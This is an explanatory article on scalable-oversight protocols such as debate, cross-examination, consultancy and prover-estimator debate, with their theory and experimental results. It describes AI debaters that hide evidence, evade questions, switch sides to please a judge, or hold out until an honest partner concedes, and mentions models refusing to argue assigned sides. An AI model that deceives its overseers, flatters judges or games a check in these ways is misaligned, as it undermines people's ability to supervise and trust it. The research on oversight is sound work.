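# The shared structure of debate, cross-examination and related protocols for judging AI claims

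## What these protocols are and the parts they share

Debate, cross-examination, consultancy and a few related procedures help people judge an AI system's claims that they could not check unaided. They belong to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. One or more AI systems argue before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model standing in for one, and the judge reaches a verdict after reading far less than a full check would require.

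A *protocol* is the set of rules for such an exchange. The rules cover who may say what and in which order, what the judge sees, and how the arguing parties earn rewards. The arguing parties are the *players*; in some experiments, human experts stand in for AI systems. The *judge* gives the verdict and has less time, knowledge or skill than the players. An *honest player* argues for the correct answer and says only what it believes.

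Developers need such rules because of the way they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. A rating can reflect only what the rater can notice. Suppose a firm hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays more for answers that look better to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to spend a week getting an answer right if a quick, fluent, wrong one earns the same fee, and the wrong answer may earn more when the truth is counterintuitive.

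Paying for a more careful rater soon becomes too expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, only a human can judge whether a clause is right, and an expert would have to read the whole document to produce a single training label. Having the model explain itself doesn't help much either. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites fact-checking research in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

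### Five protocols

**Debate.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most of the others descend from it. Two players see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then judges which player gave the most true and useful information, and one player's win is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of objection and reply rather than a full comparison of the two places. The exchange ends when one player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

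In **debate with cross-examination**, a player may also question separate copies of its opponent. The copies cannot communicate, so an opponent that changes its story to suit each question risks contradicting itself in front of the judge. This is easy to do with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, one can query the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed.

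Theorists also use the word for a simpler game, in which one player writes out a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the version for computations that involve chance. The prover states a probability for the next bit of the computation. If the cross-examiner accepts it, the game continues. If the cross-examiner aborts, the verifier rules only on that probability.

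In **consultancy**, a single player argues for one answer, and the judge may question the player before deciding. Experimenters usually assign the side at random, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, treats this setup as a stand-in for RLHF. Zhang and colleagues point out that everyday use has the same structure, with one person questioning one model about its answer.

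In the **answer plus critic** protocol, one player produces an answer and a second, the critic, looks for faults in it. Irving and colleagues treat this as a step towards debate, because a criticism can itself be mistaken and then needs its own critic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows such an exchange over a large software change. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function, the reviewer points to one library call, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge now has to look up a version number but doesn't have to read the rest of the code.

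The same paper introduces **prover-estimator debate**, a protocol with unequal roles. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one subclaim for the next round and alleges that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The estimator can therefore doubt an argument without finding the error in it.

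All five protocols come from different settings of the same parts.

| Protocol | Opposition | Decomposition | Commitment | Judge's budget | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two players with opposed interests | Players narrow the dispute to one line of argument | Each player states its answer at the start | One short transcript | Zero-sum: the judge picks a winner |
| Debate with cross-examination | Two players, who may also question copies of each other | Players narrow the dispute to one subclaim or one step | Copies that cannot communicate must agree | The disputed point and any contradiction on show | Zero-sum |
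| Consultancy | None, apart from the judge's own questions | Whatever the judge thinks to ask about | The record of the conversation | The whole conversation, including the work of finding questions | The consultant gains when the judge accepts its answer |
| Answer plus critic | A critic of the finished answer | The critic singles out a fault | The answer stays fixed under review | The criticism and the passage at issue | Varies; the critic usually gains from faults that the judge confirms |
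| Prover-estimator debate | An estimator that may doubt any subclaim | The prover splits the claim and chooses where to continue | Probabilities must fit together from round to round | One small question in the last round | Zero-sum, with payments in every round that grow towards the end |

The choice in one column affects the others. Consultancy, for instance, has no opponent, so the judge has to come up with the right questions, which is hard because the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

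Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for a different method, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer becomes the output. No copy has an incentive to expose another's error, and there is no judge, so agreement is the only evidence that an answer is right. If the copies all learned the same mistake in training, the vote will confirm it. The protocols in the table instead depend on a judge who can side with a lone objector.

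### Training reward and check on a finished answer

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses for a protocol. It can supply the reward in training, so that honesty becomes the model's best policy, or it can run when somebody uses the model, to catch a false answer before anyone acts on it.

In the scheme proposed by Irving and colleagues, debates take place during training. Afterwards the model can state its answer without a debate, since a model trained against a strong opponent should already pick the answer it can defend. Zhang and colleagues consider a fixed model and one person who must decide whether to accept one claim. The 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues falls between these two. Humans judge disputes during training. Later the two models still debate, with no human present, and the user trusts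 the first model's answer unless the second objects.

The judge's accuracy is the natural measure when a protocol is used to check a finished answer, but it can mislead when the protocol is used for training. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with OpenTrust, a deliberately empty protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, so the judge would be more than 90 percent accurate without providing any supervision.

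They propose instead comparing a player's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. If the judge believes a truthful player with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in favour of truth. Under OpenTrust, this difference is zero. Michael made a similar distinction in October 2024, saying that the experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the aim was to train models that are reliably truthful.

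### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a protocol to be both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that an honest player defending a true claim wins, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that a false claim loses, whatever its defender does. In a debate, soundness assumes that an honest opponent contests the claim.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model tells a conference organiser that a schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests the claim by comparing selected speaker and room requirements with fixed records. Completeness means that the organiser accepts the claim if the schedule has no conflicts and the model answers properly. Soundness means that the organiser rejects the claim if two sessions clash, however persuasively the model argues.

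Suppose the schedule must meet 50 requirements and violates one. A single check, chosen at random, finds the violation with probability 1/50. The organiser would need 149 independent random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it, which is more than the 50 needed to check every requirement in turn. If an opponent is able to search the schedule and find the violation, the judge needs only one comparison to confirm it.

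When the person checking can make mistakes, each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be caught but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes in a protocol that rejects a claim at the first failed check. If the organiser misreads one comparison in a hundred, a faultless schedule passes all 50 checks only about 60 percent of the time.

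The formal definition therefore uses probabilities. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a protocol has completeness *c* and soundness *s*, with *c* above one half and *s* below it. When the claim is true, its honest defender convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. When the claim is false, a defender with unlimited computing time convinces the judge with probability at most *s*, as long as the opponent is honest. One of their protocols achieves *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. Repetition widens this gap, and a majority over 101 independent runs gives the right verdict about 98 percent of the time.

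### Human judgment as an oracle

Theorists need a model of a human judge to prove anything about one. They use an *oracle*, a box that answers small questions and whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. They measure the amount of supervision by the number of questions the judge has to ask the box.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning, whose instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The first player leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human would call it flawed. If the second player disputes this estimate, human raters look at that study. The first player wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise the second player wins. The raters never assess the rest of the review. The players also need the oracle, but they consult it by predicting what people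 would say, which takes no human time.

An obvious weakness of the model is that the oracle's answers define what counts as correct. The oracle may answer at random, as in the caffeine case, but it can't be wrong, because there is no independent truth to check its answers against. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the human as a fallible checker of facts that hold independently, which requires an estimate of how often the human is wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box. They prove a limit on what any protocol can achieve under that assumption and conclude that further progress requires relaxing it.

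### From interactive proofs to debate

Completeness and soundness come from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists founded in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. Theorists use complexity classes, which sort problems by the resources they require, to describe how hard a problem such a verifier can handle.

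*P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the length of the question. *NP* contains those for which a "yes" is quick to check once somebody supplies the evidence, as with a completed sudoku. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. *NEXP* contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. Each class contains the one before it.

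Irving and colleagues mapped kinds of supervision onto this ladder, modelling the judge as a fast algorithm. A judge who must produce the answers can supervise problems in P. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the judge only has to recognise a good answer, which raises the limit to NP. Debate between perfect players raises it to PSPACE, because each exchange of moves narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains. Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, raises it to NEXP. These results assume players with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call them analogies, which suggest that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system.

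Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can in principle convince a fast verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, which is as far as debate reaches, so the second player needs a justification. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find one in computations that consult an oracle, a black box such as human judgment. The classical results require an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. With an oracle, Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general, but the debate result does. The paper also shows that one prover can be enough in special cases, for example when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong.

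Researchers had studied contests between provers before 2018. Li and colleagues trace the idea to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines by Ashok Chandra and co-authors, and Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a training method in which a human answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones. They also had the example of AlphaZero, which learned superhuman Go by playing against itself. A novice can count the score at the end of a Go game without being able to assess any of AlphaZero's moves.

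### What "reaching the truth" means

As these researchers use the phrase, a protocol reaches the truth when the judge's verdict is correct because honest play wins. A judge may also pick the right answer because the player defending the wrong one argued badly, but that gives no assurance that the judge would be right against a better liar. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define success through the players' incentives. The protocol succeeds if, at every equilibrium of the game (roughly, a point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy), the answering player gives correct answers to almost all questions.

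Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Chen and colleagues say that debate needs two equally able models with proper incentives to argue, and that at least one must be truthful. They doubt that these conditions are realistic.

The 2023 theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover only problems whose solutions people could verify by very extensive reflection. For these problems, the theorems show that debate can reduce the effort to a fixed number of human judgments. If people would endorse the wrong answer even after unlimited reflection, an honest player that knows the right one is not guaranteed to win.

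## Choosing between one adviser and two opposed players

A designer first decides how many players the judge will hear and whether their interests will conflict. In consultancy, a single adviser controls what the judge sees. An adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out the fact that would refute it. Zhang and colleagues note that in experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

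An opponent gains by bringing that fact up. The judge can then weigh a false claim against the best objection an equally able player can find, instead of having to think of one. When Michael presented his group's work in 2024, someone asked whether rewarding a model for winning would also teach it to manipulate people. He called this a common worry and said one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation.

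### Whether a lie is harder to tell than to refute

The case for two opposed players depends on a lie being easier to refute than to tell. If a liar can meet every objection with another plausible statement, the judge hears two confident experts contradict each other and learns only that they disagree. Refuting a lie can be expected to be easier because a false account, unlike a true one, usually conflicts with some of the other facts the judge can check, and a good opponent will look for those conflicts.

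Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the asymmetry on a reading task. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models and rated each on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. They also calculated separate ratings for defending the correct answer and the wrong one. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. But the task helped the honest side, because debaters could quote from a story that the judge had not read, and software confirmed that the quotations were real.

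The truth seems to have a much smaller advantage when no opponent is present. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how well language models persuade people in conversation. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Telling the truth also gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. People need oversight protocols for exactly the questions on which they have no firm opinion. A lone adviser loses little by lying about those questions, so any penalty has to come from another participant.

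Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a debater defending a wrong answer isn't necessarily lying. If it sincerely believes that answer, it may argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the right one. They therefore used questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. To find out what four models believed, they asked each question five times and then again in different words. All four models gave stable answers to 145 of the 300 questions. The models then debated those questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge, and all four had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

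Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is the harder task, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. Haiku, the judge, picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that it largely followed its own opinion. If the debaters tended to share that opinion, a model arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's belief too. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment could not show whether debate brought the judge closer to the truth. One result also counts against the claim that lying is harder. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without being told what their writer believed, it rated the arguments that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

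### Sides, roles and turns

Most experimenters assign each debater a side, which guarantees that the judge hears a case for each answer. It also lets them correct for some answers being easier to defend. Khan and colleagues did this by swapping sides in their tournament matches and averaging the results. But assignment makes a model argue for answers it would never give on its own, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with RLHF often refuse to do so. Developers also need to know how a protocol handles the mistakes a model makes when it chooses its own answer.

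In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested versions in which a player picks its own side. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so a developer who used their verdicts as a training reward would reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In *open debate*, one player chooses an answer and the other has to argue against it. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first player was right, and much better when it was wrong.

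Letting players choose their side also has a weakness, because they may argue against their own beliefs to suit the judge. Before each model chose a side, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose personality they had designed to clash with the model's belief. The models frequently switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Having an opponent made no consistent difference. The two GPT models switched more often in debate than in consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often. A designer who lets players choose sides therefore has good reason not to tell them about the judge.

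The two players can also have different jobs, with one proposing an answer and the other criticising it. In the symmetrical form, each player defends a different answer, which suits multiple-choice questions. But someone then attacks the right answer every time, so the judge learns nothing from the mere existence of an objection. A critic who is free to agree avoids this problem, because the judge can learn from whether it objects. A critic also suits tasks such as programming, where there is one piece of work to assess and no obvious rival for a second player to defend. However, if the critic misses a fault or keeps quiet about it, nobody else will raise it.

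Turn order also matters. Irving and colleagues had the players alternate, so the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest point and make a final point that nobody can answer. Carro and colleagues tried this format with six pairings of models and 290 debates per pairing. In five pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, both players wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, so neither had the last word. Khan and colleagues could also show the judge each debate in both orders and average the verdicts, which cancels any bias towards the text that comes first. This doesn't work when players take turns, because swapping the texts would put replies before the statements they answer. But when players write at the same time, points made in the last round go unanswered on both sides, and a debate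 of only one round contains no rebuttal.

### Experiments with a hidden text

To compare protocols, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. In the main approach, which Michael calls *sandwiching*, a non-expert judges with the protocol's help, and the experimenters check whether the verdicts reach an expert's standard. Repeatable tests of this kind are hard to set up, so most early studies substituted people or models with access to a long text for the experts, and a judge who had not read it for the non-expert.

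In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write one convincing argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full passage then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges again did about as well with the arguments as without them.

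Michael and his co-workers did find a gain from debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They hired debaters from New York University's debate team to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words before judges who had not seen the stories. The debaters could show the judge certified quotations. They introduced consultancy as a baseline, and debate was significantly more accurate and used the judge's time and reading more efficiently. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was not effective, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Comparing the human and GPT-4 players, Michael and his co-workers found evidence that skilled players make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

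By the time of Khan and colleagues' study, language models could act as the debaters. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or very roughly 5,000 words. The exchanges ran for three rounds and 900 words in total. To make the players more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most convincing one. They recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase. The test sets contained 153 questions for the human judges and 400 for the AI judges.

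| Accuracy, percent | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more (estimate) |
| AI judge | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

In debate, human judges came close to the accuracy expected of readers with the whole story, but the AI judge scored well below what it achieved when it had the text. When Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the players were, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since models will keep getting more persuasive.

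Michael later drew attention to a problem with the second half of that result. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, whatever the consultant said. In this design, a judge like that cannot do better than chance. Let *a* be the probability that the judge believes a consultant who defends the right answer, and *b* the probability that it believes one who defends the wrong answer. If the experimenters assign each side half the time, then

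accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*).

With *a* = *b* = 0.9, accuracy is 0.45 + 0.05, or 50 percent. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer, and chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, the same gullible judge is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. Assigned consultancy therefore discards whatever the consultant knows, and a protocol can beat it without being very useful. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They kept the baseline because it simulates a worst case of RLHF, in which the human rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The 74 percent is not evidence of good supervision either, because it comes from the consultant's knowledge.

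Hiding the text gives debate a second advantage. A judge who has not read the story starts near 50 percent accuracy, so almost any reliable fact helps, and verified quotations supply such facts. If one player leaves out the decisive sentence, the other can quote it, and the judge only has to recognise that it settles the question. With a hard physics problem, the judge can read the whole question and still not follow the reasoning, and there may be no sentence to quote that would help.

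Kenton and colleagues tested how much this matters on nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the players had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the players saw, so it was at a disadvantage only if it was the weaker model. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

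Debate beat assigned consultancy on all the tasks. A judge answering the question alone was harder to beat. Where the article was hidden from the judge, debate did better than a judge answering alone without the article, but not better than one that could read it. On the remaining tasks, judges weaker than the players gained little or nothing from debate. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because they suspected that the judge models had far more training in answering questions than in assessing debates.

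*Double consultancy* is a further control, used to test whether the conflict of interest matters or whether two arguments are just better than one. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other, and the judge reads both. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael compared this with debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). When each player speaks only once, the two formats look the same to the judge, and judges were equally accurate under both before the models were trained. After training, judges were more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants. Some of the benefit of opposition therefore comes from what a model learns to write when it expects a rival, and that benefit won't appear in experiments with models that haven't been trained to debate.

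### Weak judges who can see the whole task

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without the two features that had favoured it. The judges saw the whole task, and no player had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic then stated whether it agreed, and the two made their cases simultaneously over two rounds. The judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the same proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

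The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and produces an output grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the hidden target grid.

The results are in *macro-F1*, a score that stops a judge from doing well by accepting everything. Take the wrong solutions first. *Recall* is the share of them that the judge rejects, and *precision* is the share of its rejections that are deserved. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

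F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either is low. Right solutions get their own F1 in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two values.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70 percent accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is 80 percent accurate, only ten points better, but its macro-F1 is 0.76.

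Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. They scored the verdicts and reviewed samples of the transcripts to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem itself.

| Players and judge | Task | Solved alone: player, judge | Gain from debate in macro-F1 points (95% interval) | Judge did its own check: consultancy, debate |
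|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

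Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points overall. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement if the verdicts serve as training rewards, because rewarding a bad solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

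Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which they measured by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in every pairing. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge alone.

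A rerun of the first pairing supports this. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, the same size as the players, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate's score barely changed (0.833 to 0.837), but consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.805 because the stronger judge was already noticing most of what a critic would have pointed out.

The other condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge should trace the program on that input. The gpt-oss-20B judge often summarised the disagreement instead. In consultancy, 82 percent of its correct verdicts were based on its own check, compared with 31 percent in debate. The critic's presence seems to have made this judge less careful.

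There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data cannot show what happens when only one condition fails. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis. The two null results are also consistent with a gain of up to about three to five points. A more basic limit is that the judges who benefited were about as reliable as the critic, scoring within three points of it, and nobody had trained the critics to mislead.

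The rebuttals were unnecessary. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A second consultant was no substitute for the critic. It raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points in one Qwen pairing, which is within the noise, and lowered it by 5.6 points in the other. For verdicts on finished answers, the judge needed only one independent check. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which the study did not cover.

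### Doing without an opponent

A critic better than the judge is not always available. Zhang and colleagues use a single model and ask when its answers to the judge's questions should count as evidence. They require each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model replies. In their conference-schedule example, drawing requirements at random from a complete list provides that chance.

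Their protocol keeps a running score. Let *q* be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the human carries out correctly, and let *c* be a lower limit on the probability that the human does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. If a check fails, the judge rejects the claim and the review ends. The judge accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that the judge will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual risk never exceeds *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far. If an honest model answers each question adequately with probability at least *a*, and reaching the threshold takes *K* passed checks, the judge accepts a true claim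 with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*.

A claim about the product of two matrices illustrates the benefit of small checks. If the judge multiplies the matrices directly and does so correctly 93.8 percent of the time, the risk of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2 percent, above the example's 5 percent limit. A quick randomised test, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones and compares the results. It exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such tests, each performed correctly about 99 percent of the time, reduce the risk to 3.3 percent and still accept a right product with probability at least 91 percent. These reliability figures are assumptions, and direct multiplication would also meet the targets if it were easy enough for the judge.

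The judge doesn't need an opponent here because the structure of the task determines *q*, the chance of finding a fault. For a disputed diagnosis or the design of an experiment, nobody has a complete list of requirements to draw from, so *q* is unknown and the judge has to guess where to look. In simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, Zhang and colleagues had a second language model play the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

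Jiang and colleagues keep two players but don't set them against each other. In *disagreement resolution*, two consultants start with different answers. On each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and decides.

The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each consultant defended its original answer throughout.

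| Method | Average accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| First answer of the stronger consultant | 64.6 |

Tossing a coin between the two consultants' answers would have been right 50 percent of the time, so debate did not help these judges find the right one. That fits the findings of Elasky and colleagues, since a judge this weak may be unable to check what either side says.

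The judge contributed little to the higher score for disagreement resolution. The consultants agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. If the judge had known which consultant was stronger, it would have done slightly better on average by ignoring the discussion and taking that consultant's first answer. When Jiang and colleagues tried more capable judges, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, debate scored about three to four points higher than disagreement resolution.

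Consultants can also agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o was prone to this, with 36 percent of its recorded moves being switches from the right answer to the wrong one, even though the consultants were instructed to seek the truth together. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants follow such instructions, and they say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. This comparison seems too generous to their protocol. A dishonest consultant could hold out until the honest one gave in, and the judge would then almost certainly accept the agreed answer. In debate the honest player cannot concede, so the judge at least hears the objection.

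## Breaking a claim into parts the judge can check

An opponent's objection helps only if the judge can tell whether it is right, and in a difficult field the objection may be as hard to assess as the original answer. Most designs therefore add *decomposition*, which replaces a claim with smaller subclaims that together determine whether it is true. The players break up the disputed claim, then one of its subclaims, and so on until they reach a subclaim the judge can check.

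### What went wrong in free-text debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe trials that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Human experts played the debaters. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One of them concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same.)

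The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They had first planned to test whether debate beat a baseline, such as showing the judge a single explanation. They switched to the fixed target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage and because the target was quicker to measure.

In the early debates, the players took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and online crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but the verdicts were still unreliable when the team brought in able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

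Much of the trouble came from evasion. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question of its own. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Debaters often ended up repeating their most compelling point in slightly different words.

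The dishonest debater could also frame the problem wrongly and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater was so busy attacking this argument that it never got to present a better one.

### Narrowing the dispute round by round

The team's answer was *recursive debate*, in which each round takes up one disputed point from the round before. Barnes and colleagues set out the rules below.

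1. One player defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write at the same time, and each supports its position with two to four subclaims. The whole argument may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Each player reads the other's argument and may object to particular subclaims or to the way they fit together. A player's objections may also take up at most 250 characters.
3. Each player concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
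4. If any objection is still in dispute, one such objection and the claim it attacks become the topic of a new round.
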